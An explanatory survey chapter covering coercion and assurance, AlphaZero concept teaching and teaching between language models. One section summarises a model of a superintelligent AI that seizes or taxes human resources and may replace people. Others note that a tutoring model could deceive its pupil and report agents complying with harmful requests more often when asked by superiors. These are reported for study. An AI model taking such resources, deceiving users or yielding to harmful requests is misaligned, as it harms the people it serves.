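Every compellent threat contains a promise, usually unspoken, that the challenger will not carry out the threat if the target complies. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) argues that coercion often fails because targets do not believe this promise. Whatever makes the challenger's threat more credible tends to make its promise less credible, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. Pauly (2024) applied the idea to the Iranian nuclear negotiations in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*.

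An army massed on the border makes an invasion more likely if the target refuses, but also easier if the target agrees. A large coalition can impose harsher sanctions than one state, but no single member can promise that the others will lift them. A challenger may also attach several demands to one punishment, so meeting one demand may bring little relief. South Africa's leaders in the 1980s, for example, expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if they conceded on nuclear weapons.

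The argument can be put in a short formula. Let p be the chance of punishment after defiance and q the chance of punishment after compliance. Let D be the harm that the punishment does, and c the cost of yielding, including whatever the target has to give up. Defiance then costs the target pD on average, while compliance costs c + qD. The target does better to comply if

(p − q)D > c

Suppose D is 100 and c is 20. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, the left side is 50 and the target should yield. If the challenger builds up its forces until p is 0.9, but this also raises q to 0.8, the left side falls to 10 and the target should defy the threat. The threat is now much more believable, but the target has less reason to obey it.

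A harsher punishment can make up for a weak promise, but only if complying makes the punishment less likely. If D rises to 300 while p and q stay at 0.9 and 0.8, the left side is 30 and the target should again yield. If p and q are equal, no amount of harm is enough, because the target faces the same risk whether or not it complies. This is the assurance condition from the prescription example, and it is a matter of degree. A target doesn't need to be sure that the challenger will keep its word, only that complying reduces the danger enough to justify what it gives up.

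The other explanations for failed threats fit the same formula. c is larger if strong states demand more or if yielding damages a state's reputation. Pauly's explanation works through q instead, which affects whether side payments can work. A side payment made in advance lowers the net cost of yielding but does nothing to reassure a government that expects an invasion. A promise of later payment is open to the same doubt as the promise not to punish.

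### Iraq and Libya

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States and its allies used sanctions and the threat of force to make Iraq give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Iraq destroyed its programmes and let inspectors in but disclosed only what it thought they already knew. Its leaders gradually concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, and Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or without them.

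Cebul and colleagues quote a similar complaint that Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam's ministers, made to the inspectors. Aziz said that even if Iraq went from meeting 20% of the requirements to 70%, the other side might make no progress in return, and that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack whether or not it complied. On this view, p and q were nearly equal, so compliance would only have added c to Iraq's losses.

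Iraq's own concealment contributed to the problem, along with broken or doubtful promises. By hiding part of its past, Iraq gave its opponents reason to think that it was also hiding weapons, and it had no simple way to prove that nothing was left. The patient whose doctor never sees her empty pill organiser has the same problem, but Iraq's opponents also suspected it of lying. A full confession might have helped, but it might also have revealed things that made the United States more hostile. Pauly treats the fear of such revelations as another reason why targets expect punishment after they comply.

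Libya also faced a serious threat, but it received better assurances. Muammar Gaddafi negotiated with the United States and Britain in 2003, the year they invaded Iraq, and worried that they would attack even if he disarmed. He repeatedly asked for assurances that Washington would not seek to overthrow him, and received them before he dismantled his nuclear programme. The American and British governments also kept possible opponents of a deal out of the talks. They showed the Libyans intelligence about Libya's dealings with the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, so that Gaddafi could see that confessing would reveal little they did not already know.

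In the Libyan case, the invasion of Iraq probably raised p, which fits the common reading that it frightened Gaddafi into giving way. But the invasion also gave him a reason to fear that disarming would not save him, and he responded by asking for more assurance. The timing alone cannot show how much the assurances added. The formula allows for both the threat and the assurances to have mattered, since each widens the gap between p and q if it is credible.

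Eight years later, in 2011, American and British aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi. Cebul and colleagues say that the United States arguably broke its word. Any government considering a similar bargain can now look to this example, so the intervention probably raised q for targets that had nothing to do with Libya.

### Testing assurances in an experiment

Historical cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a promise, so Cebul and colleagues ran an experiment. In March 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to imagine being policy advisers in a crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. If the United States refuses, China will start harassing American forces in the East China Sea.

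The researchers randomly varied two facts. Respondents read that either China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and that China had either kept to a 2020 territorial agreement with Vietnam or since pressed Vietnam for more. All respondents then judged how likely China was to challenge the American presence if the United States refused the demand, and how likely China was to do so even if it agreed. These two questions correspond closely to p and q.

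A record of restraint made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. It raised their confidence in China's promise by about a third of a point on a five-point scale and had no detectable effect on how seriously they took the threat. So a state can apparently make its assurances more credible without weakening its threats, but it has to have shown restraint beforehand.

The results for military power support only half of the assurance dilemma. Chinese superiority made the promise less credible by about 0.2 points, but it made the threat more credible by about 0.4. On balance, respondents became less willing to resist a stronger China, because p rose by more than q.

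This seems to conflict with Sechser's finding that better-armed challengers succeed less often. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so p could still rise considerably. When everyone already believes a state's threats, extra power can raise p only a little and may mostly raise q. This may well have been true of the United States after the Cold War, but the experiment did not test it. The respondents were also members of the public advising a superpower, and the leaders of a small state under threat might weigh the same facts differently. The experiment is better evidence that people consider what will happen after they comply than it is of how often greater power makes a state's threats less successful.

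### What might restrain a superintelligence

Finland could still inflict losses on the Soviet Union in a war. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers a stronger party, an AI system, that people may be unable to hurt at all. Its abilities are far beyond any human's, it gives no weight to human welfare, and it wants resources that people own. In Thompson's example, it wants zinc to make paperclips. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and Thompson asks what would keep it from taking everything.

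Thompson first considers a case in which people can still punish an AI for stealing zinc, for instance by cutting off its electricity. They will do so if the theft harms them more than punishing the AI would. The AI foresees this and buys the zinc, because it would rather trade than steal and be punished. If punishing the AI would harm people more than the theft does, their threat isn't credible and the AI steals. Here the weaker party makes the threat, which needs to be as credible as a great power's.

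Next, Thompson assumes that the AI is too strong for anyone to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. People can move part of their production to a rival that takes less. The AI then has two main options. It can take everything at once, which brings S now but only a small income s in each later period, because people have moved away. Or it can take a moderate amount T in every period and leave people enough that they prefer to stay. Let δ be the value today of one unit of income in the next period, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for a more patient AI. Moderate taking is worth T/(1 − δ) in total and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ), so the AI holds back if

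δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the threshold is 60/90, or two-thirds. An AI will leave people enough to stay if it values next period's income at 70% of today's, but it will take everything if it values that income at 60%.

Even without rivals, a long time horizon can have the same effect. People who have lost everything have little reason to produce more zinc, so s is low even though they cannot leave. The same inequality determines whether the AI plunders people or taxes them. The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has an interest in his subjects' prosperity because he lives off it. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since software can have backups and has no natural lifespan. Thompson also warns that giving AI systems only short-term goals to make them safer could backfire, because an impatient system would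 have more reason to plunder.

This is a very limited kind of safety. Thompson concedes that the relationship could amount to slavery, in which the AI provides food and healthcare because healthy people produce more. But a long horizon gives the stronger party a reason to keep its promise, which was missing in the cases of Saddam and Gaddafi. An AI that intends to tax people for centuries loses income if it ruins them. Thompson suggests that it might even bind itself to a fixed tax schedule so that people would dare to produce more. People would still have to judge how patient the AI was, which might be hard.

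In Thompson's last case, an AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, leaving almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance and wait for people to produce it. It will do so if the zinc, discounted for the delay, is worth more to it than leaving people alone.

Unless people can impose sanctions, these results depend on human production being worth more to the AI than what it could gain by removing people. Thompson defends this assumption by appealing to comparative advantage, since the AI's computing power could have more valuable uses than producing zinc. But as with the ants, the stronger party may want the weaker one's land more than its labour.

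Under this inequality, patience can restrain the AI only if s is smaller than T. Suppose the AI could remove people and run its own mines on their land for an income of 50 in each later period, instead of the 40 it gets by taxing them. With S still at 100, the threshold for δ becomes 60/50, or 1.2, which δ can never reach. Patience would then make matters worse for people, because a patient AI would put more value on the extra income from replacing them.

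Thompson briefly discusses a self-sufficient AI that harms people only as a side effect, as a factory does when it pollutes a river. Such an AI would have little reason to steal, and people might offer it something in exchange for doing less damage. But they would need to own something that the AI wants and could not more easily make or seize.

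## AlphaZero's chess ideas taught to grandmasters

Chess players who study a superhuman program may lack the concepts behind its moves, whereas Finland's leaders had every concept they needed to understand Stalin's demands. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted ideas from the program and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. The players were asked to find AlphaZero's move in positions they had not seen before. All four did better after the lesson, but the study had no control group.

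### What only the machine knows

Schut and colleagues use M for the machine's concepts, knowledge and abilities, and H for those of people. The overlap, M∩H, is what both have, such as the knowledge that a queen is worth more than a knight. H−M is what only people have, and M−H is what only the machine has. Most research on the inner workings of AI models stays in the overlap, because researchers look for concepts they can already name. The best-known candidate for M−H is move 37 in the second Go game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's move surprised Lee and the commentators, and people still discuss it.

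A program can also be superhuman just because it calculates more. People can't learn to examine thousands of positions a second, so the study looks for new ideas and new ways of using old ones.

### Finding a concept in the network

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search plays out the suggestions and picks the best line. As the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Layer 19, the last in the network's main body, produces 16,384 of them.

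Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a vector v, which assigns a weight to each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present. They look for v as follows:

1. They take positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagree about the best move. Whatever explains the stronger version's choice was probably learned late in training.
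2. They run the search and record the activations along the line AlphaZero chose, z⁺, and along a worse line, z⁻.
3. They solve

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

The index t counts the moves along a line, and T is the line's length, either 5 or 10. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and keeping it small pushes most weights to zero. The solution is the simplest score that is at least as high on the chosen line as on the worse one at every step. Other worse lines, which branch off at later moves, add more inequalities. If AlphaZero chose its line to avoid something, the inequalities reverse.

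Suppose a layer had only three activations. After one move they are (3, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (3, 2, 2) on the worse one, and after two moves they are (1, 6, 4) and (2, 3, 4). The vector (0, 1, 0), which picks out the middle number, scores the chosen line higher both times, 5 to 2 and then 6 to 3. As published, the problem also has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible sum. One has to exclude it, for example by requiring the chosen line to score higher by some minimum margin. With a margin of 3, (0, 1, 0) is the best solution in this example.

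The method also works on concepts that already have names. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the inequalities in layer 19 held in 99% of unseen cases for the presence of particular pieces, and in 92% for the themes of a standard set of strategy puzzles.

### Two filters

Many of these vectors represent familiar ideas or fit only a single position. The researchers therefore kept a concept only if another AI agent could learn it and it added something that human games lacked.

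To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers collected "prototypes", positions that satisfied the concept's inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. It trained on some of the prototypes by imitating the final version's move preferences, and the researchers then tested it on prototypes it had not seen. It learned a concept faster from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought it to a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play.

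This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The paper attributes the loss to the requirement that the student start with less than 20% agreement, so a concept could fail because the available students already knew too much of it. The figure does not mean that 97.6% of AlphaZero's ideas are unteachable.

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. The researchers fed 17,184 positions from each source through the network. In layer 19, AlphaZero's positions produced activations that varied in 8,269 independent directions, against 7,857 for the human ones. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k directions taken from the human games, uʰ, and from k taken from AlphaZero's, uᵃ. The novelty score is the difference between the errors that remain:

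minᵦ ‖v − Σ βᵢuʰᵢ‖² − minᵧ ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵃᵢ‖²

The coefficients β and γ are the values that give the closest fit. A positive score means AlphaZero's games fit the concept better than human games do, and a concept passed only if its score was positive for every k tested. This test removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original vectors.

The filter is a reasonable proxy for novelty, but an idea can be missing from grandmasters' games because they thought it too risky. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that any new concept may be closely related to old ones, such as sacrificing a piece for a long-term advantage.

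### The queen goes to c1

In one of the resulting positions, White's queen and rooks are on the kingside (the right half of the board), near a weakened black king. Most strong players would continue the attack with Rxh5, capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, withdrawing the queen to White's back row so that it can go to c4 and the other pieces can regroup on the left. This relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but the attack cannot break through, and regrouping is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

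The grandmaster given this position chose Rxh5 and thought it was the only way for White to equalise. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players are primed to continue on the side where their pieces are already active, while AlphaZero changes plans more easily. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify.

### Four grandmasters

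The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of them past or present world champions in some form of the game. Three had ratings between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. The player chose a move in each position without help.
2. The player studied the same positions together with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
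3. The player chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to or explained the ideas in words. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The paper reports 36 to 48 puzzles per player, but this apparently counts the puzzles repeated in the second phase twice, so each player saw roughly 24 to 32 different positions.

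| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If the 13 concepts are the sample, this mix of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would still be unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence for it would be much weaker than the published figure suggests.

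### Other explanations for the gains

The study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of any improvement came from learning the concept rather than from other effects of the lesson. The researchers could have shown some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then given them the same final puzzles. They made this kind of comparison for the student network but not for the grandmasters, because top grandmasters have little time and the researchers preferred to test more concepts.

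Priming is probably the most plausible alternative explanation for the improvement. A player who has just seen a dozen quiet, strange solutions may start to distrust the obvious move, which would help on the final puzzles whatever concept they tested. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the improvement, but argue that players at this level already look for unobvious moves. With only four puzzles per concept, the random split may also have put the easier ones in the final phase by chance.

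A blogger on the chess site Lichess doubts, in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, that the grandmasters lacked the concepts to begin with. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5 and lets a pawn drive it back to e3, which weakens the pawns around Black's king. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3. Provoking a pawn this way is an old idea, but here it matters because a queen sacrifice several moves later works only if the pawn has moved. The blogger suspects that grandmasters often know the idea but miss a critical move when calculating. If so, the low scores in the first phase don't show that AlphaZero had concepts the grandmasters lacked.

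Players may also have learned more than their scores show, because a player may understand an idea and have good reason not to use it. In the final phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. One grandmaster objected to a move that forced a draw, because other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent chances to make mistakes. AlphaZero chooses moves as if its opponent were equally strong, so its choice can be correct and still be poor advice for a tournament.

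### How much of AlphaZero's knowledge can people learn?

Even a perfect score would show only that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, because the study's filters select for teachable ones. The grandmasters saw only concepts that another AI agent had already learned, and the method finds only concepts that a weighted sum of activations can represent. The grandmasters were also among the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, so the results are weak evidence of what a club player could learn.

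Weaker players may be able to learn some ideas but not use them, because the ideas depend on calculation they can't do. In one position AlphaZero keeps the queens on the board and moves its own into a corner, which is safe only if White has calculated every black attack correctly. The grandmaster said they would be worried about one of those attacks, and admired the tactical answer after seeing it in AlphaZero's line.

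An experiment with a much simpler task did include a control group. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026), Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues asked 1,155 people to collect points by making ten moves through a network of links. Taking the best immediate reward at every step could earn at most 2,000 points. Accepting three early losses of 50 points each gave access to links worth 400 each, for a maximum of 2,650. A learning algorithm found this strategy in about five minutes of training.

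The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first eight players were machines. Each later player chose someone from the previous generation to learn from, knowing only the candidates' average scores, and then watched and copied that player's moves. In the all-human populations, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy. In the mixed populations, people in the generation after the machines always picked it up, and it survived to the last generation in 9 of the 15. About 30% to 50% of people in those populations also described it in writing, which means many of them understood what they were copying.

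This is better evidence than the grandmaster study that people can learn from a machine something they rarely find alone. But the lesson, "accept small losses early", fits in a sentence and uses ordinary concepts. In pilot experiments, Brinkmann and colleagues found that strategies requiring long, precise sequences of moves were too complex for people to learn and pass on.

Professional Go provides less controlled evidence on whether people can learn harder lessons from AI. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the fates of different areas of the board depend on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Over that period, the areas became more interdependent and play became closer to that of strong engines, with a peak in 2016–2019. Professionals now train with engines and may well have learned this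 style from them. However, the rise began around 2008, years before AlphaGo, and the study cannot rule out other causes.

### Do stronger networks think less like people?

A network's most useful concepts may be the hardest to explain if its concepts become less human as it processes a position. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a 270-million-parameter chess-playing transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In early layers, their best method recognised the concepts with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically dropped to 50–65%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

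Lomasov and colleagues' measurements show that human concepts become harder to read in the deeper layers, but they don't establish that those layers are increasingly alien, as the researchers describe them. Once a network's choice of move is nearly determined, the network may discard information that is no longer useful without replacing it with a superhuman idea. The pattern also may not hold for every chess network. Schut and colleagues recovered strategy themes with 92% accuracy from a late layer of AlphaZero. Those themes came from the same puzzle collection, although the two studies tested them differently.

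The paper also tests the transformer on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, which makes memorised openings useless. It reports that recognition falls by 10–20%, but the detailed results show drops of roughly 1 to 12 percentage points. Even these drops suggest that the network's concepts depend partly on familiar arrangements of pieces.

### New words for machine concepts

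The grandmasters learned from examples, so nobody had to put AlphaZero's ideas into words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will need new words for such ideas, just as chess players needed "fork" and "pin" to discuss games efficiently. If researchers call something in a network "sentiment", they may assume that it matches the human concept. A new label such as "sentimentₘ" makes that assumption less likely.

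One objection is that a long enough description in ordinary language could replace a new word. Hewitt and colleagues agree that it might, but say that short words are easier to combine, as "house" is in "houseboat". They also concede that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. A useful new word has to name something just beyond what the learner can do, within what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development. This is why Schut and colleagues chose world champions as pupils.

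Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma, a small Google language model. They added an invented word to its vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word. Each training example paired a request for "a [new word] answer" with an answer that had a certain property, such as flattery or brevity. Across seven properties, using the word closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples.

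The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant and replaced the word with Gemma's description. The descriptions produced 83% of the shift that the words had produced, so they were mostly accurate. Single-word synonyms did much worse, and some made no sense to people. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also shortened the replies of Gemini, a larger Google model, so two models can apparently share a meaning that an English speaker would be unlikely to guess.

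These experiments mostly taught human concepts to a machine. They did not test whether a person can learn a machine's concept from a new word, as a chess pupil would have to.

### A tutor that models its pupil

Every grandmaster in the study received the same kind of lesson, regardless of what each had misunderstood. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose what they call agentic interpretability, in which a language model adapts its explanations over a long conversation. The model would work out what its listener knows and finds confusing, and offer help without waiting for the right question. The listener would in turn come to understand better how the model works. This differs from methods that inspect a model's internals without its participation.

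In their hypothetical chess example, a version of AlphaZero that could talk might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could then introduce a new concept called "super_chess_37", design puzzles around it and answer the player's questions. The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their moves, and Schut and colleagues also suggest adding that kind of exchange.

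A tutor that has a detailed picture of its pupil's beliefs can also more easily mislead the pupil. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach relies on a cooperative model, and they recommend inspecting the model's internals when deception would be dangerous. They also expect evaluation to be difficult because each pupil's replies change the lesson, so lessons are hard to repeat or compare.

Programs can now do at least the talking part of such a tutor's job. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a strong chess network to a small language model, which then learned to recommend a move and explain it. The combined system reached an estimated rating of 2697 on Lichess's scale for fast games, close to the median grandmaster's 2730. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen judged the explanations by the strength of the system's moves, its accuracy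 on puzzles and other language models' ratings of the prose. Measuring whether a pupil improves would test the explanations more directly, since a good move can come with a bad explanation. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) notes that, in earlier work, Go-playing language models chose suitable moves but explained them inaccurately and misused Go terms.

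## Small language models taught and instructed by larger ones

Each grandmaster in the AlphaZero study received one kind of lesson, so nobody knows how another kind would have worked. With language models, researchers can copy a small model, give each copy a different lesson, and test them all on the same questions. In such experiments, small models do gain from larger ones, but they often gain most from shorter lessons or weaker teachers.

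### Short lessons for small students

In distillation, a student model trains to reproduce a teacher model's written solutions to many problems. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) did this with ten students from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The students had between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained only on correct solutions to problems from a set of 7,500 mathematics problems.

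They compared two kinds of reasoning, using teachers with 32 billion parameters each. QwQ-32B-Preview reasons at length, trying alternatives and going back when one fails, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct writes concise solutions. They also compared a large teacher (72 billion parameters) with a small one (3 billion). The scores are average percentages over five mathematics tests, ranging from elementary problems to competition questions.

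| Student (billions of parameters) | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5 | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama 1 | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3 | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 7 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama 8 | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
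| Qwen 14 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen 32 | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 70 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Short reasoning worked better for every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer, and long reasoning worked better for every larger one. Only the three smallest students learned more from the small teacher. Li and colleagues put the boundary at 3 billion for both effects, but in their results the students of that size learned slightly more from the large teacher. Some of the differences are tiny, and one of the five tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a single answer on it moves a student's average by two-thirds of a point. The consistent pattern across the ten students is therefore better evidence than any one student's result.

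Length seems to be part of the problem. In one example, a small student trained on long reasoning kept repeating itself and never stopped. Distillation also changed the students' use of words such as "wait" and "but" more than their use of most other words, which suggests that a student can pick up the style of careful reasoning without learning to reason carefully. Li and colleagues suspect that small students also know too little about the subject. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had much less difficulty with long reasoning than a general model of the same size.

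Their remedy is to train the student on a mix of one part long reasoning to four parts short. With this mix, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short reasoning alone and 40.3 for long. Mixing the large and small teachers' solutions in the same ratio gave 45.8, about six points more than either teacher alone. The Llama student of the same size gained only about two points. This ratio was the best of several the researchers tried on the same five tests, so the results may slightly overstate its benefit.

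All of this concerns what a student can learn in training, as did the AlphaZero study's filter for teachable concepts. Instead of training the weaker model, a stronger one can also tell it how to approach a particular task.

### Following a better plan

In *Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) had one model write a plan of a sentence or two for each of 500 mathematics problems, and another model try to solve the problems using those plans. Plans by GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 25.2% to 36.4%, and of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 42.8% to 53.0%. GPT-4o-mini scored 73.8% without a plan, so its plans closed roughly a quarter to a third of the gap between it and the smaller models.

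One of the paper's examples shows how a plan can help. Someone has seven bags with the same number of coins in each, finds another bag of 53 coins, and redistributes all the coins evenly among the eight bags. The total is now over 200, and the task is to find the smallest number of coins the person could have had before finding the eighth bag. Without a plan, the model missed some of the conditions. The plan included the condition that 7x + 53 must be divisible by 8 and greater than 200, where x is the original number of coins in each bag. With that, the model could work out that x was 29 and the answer was 203. The planner had already done the part the model got wrong, so the model needed only enough algebra to use the hint.

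Weak planners are less useful. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model's plans lifted the smaller one only from 25.2% to 26.0%, and they reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 73.8% to 70.6%. (Training a strong model with a weak one's help is a separate problem.)

Anthropic sells a similar arrangement, described in *The advisor strategy* (2026), in which the weaker model decides when to ask for help. A smaller Claude model, Haiku or Sonnet, carries out a task and consults the larger Opus when it meets a decision it cannot resolve. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus's advice, according to AI Beat (2026). The advised Haiku still did worse than Sonnet working alone, according to the podcast SuperDataScience. Good advice can evidently make up for only part of a capability gap.

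### Why good plans fail

A weaker model that fails despite having a good plan may have misread the plan, lacked the skill to carry it out, or lost track of the steps. Lack of skill most likely explains the failures recorded in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026). Aghzal, Stein and Yao gave three small models correct plans, based on experts' annotations, for 104 tasks on live websites. A plan had about three steps, such as going to the page that sells electronic gift cards. GPT-5-nano, the best of the three, completed every step in 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%.

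The errors look more like trouble operating the website than misunderstanding where to go. About 34% of GPT-5-nano's actions had no effect on the page, and 32% of its attempts to go directly to an address failed because the address did not exist. In about a tenth of the failures, it repeated one action more than three times. However, GPT-5-nano also judged whether each step had succeeded, and the researchers did not separately test whether the models understood the steps.

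*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite, that planning matters more than execution. It tested pairs of models on 84 office, banking and travel tasks, and a weak planner hurt performance more than a weak executor. The two results are compatible because the executors in *PEAR* could call ready-made functions to search emails or schedule a payment, and did not have to find the right button on an unfamiliar page. Better tools reduce the skill a weak party needs to carry out an instruction.

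*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could keep track of a running total over many turns, with nearly every other difficulty removed. Each model had a list matching common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it received one word, looked up its number and added it to the total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

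Small differences in reliability have large effects on long plans. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and cannot correct its mistakes, its chance of completing t steps is p^t. This falls to one half when

t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99, that is about 69 steps, and for p = 0.999, about 693. So even if two models are almost equally reliable on a single step, one may be able to carry out plans ten times as long as the other.

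In practice p was not constant, because the models became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of a model's earlier answers. The more errors they inserted, the more new errors the model made at turn 100. Increasing a model's size did not prevent this, but training it to reason before answering did. Reasoning models were just as accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. GPT-5 with reasoning could add up more than 2,100 numbers in a single reply, while some very large models without reasoning managed only a handful.

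Models can also lose track of plans they wrote themselves, so a capability gap can't be the cause in those cases. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that with a standard method, only 22–45% of runs kept the structure of the plan the model had announced, and the share was lower for longer plans. Software that enforced the structure raised the success rate from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, but only from 36% to 44% on a set of real software bugs.

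There is less direct evidence about misreading. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) compared plans written as lists, narratives and pseudocode, and found that the best format depended on the model. More detail does not always help. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, warns that breaking a task into finer steps can leave a step with guidance that does not fit it. When Lee and colleagues had the 1-billion-parameter Llama model write its own plans, instructions on how to solve a problem lowered its score from 25.2% to 23.2%, but a simple statement of the goal raised it to 30.2%. The instructions may have been hard to follow, or they may have been bad because a weak model wrote them.

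### Obeying because of who asks

A model may understand a request and still respond differently depending on who makes it. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) studied this in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* by assigning models to 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. In some conversations, one speaker tried to persuade the other. In others, either the superior or the subordinate made a request that a model should refuse, which could be as mild as asking for a dirty joke.

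Subordinates were more easily persuaded than superiors and complied more often with harmful requests. Across six models, superiors persuaded subordinates 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points more often than the reverse. The difference in compliance with harmful requests was 2.0 to 3.7 points. With GPT-5, for example, subordinates complied with 7.4% of harmful requests from superiors, while superiors complied with 5.2% of those from subordinates.

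The effects are small and their exact size is uncertain. For one Qwen model, the difference in harmful compliance is 1.8 points in another table of the same paper, not 3.4. GPT-5 decided which replies counted as compliance, and human annotators agreed with it about 80% of the time. The study did not measure persuasion or harmful compliance between equals, so it cannot show whether high rank makes requests more effective or low rank makes them less effective.

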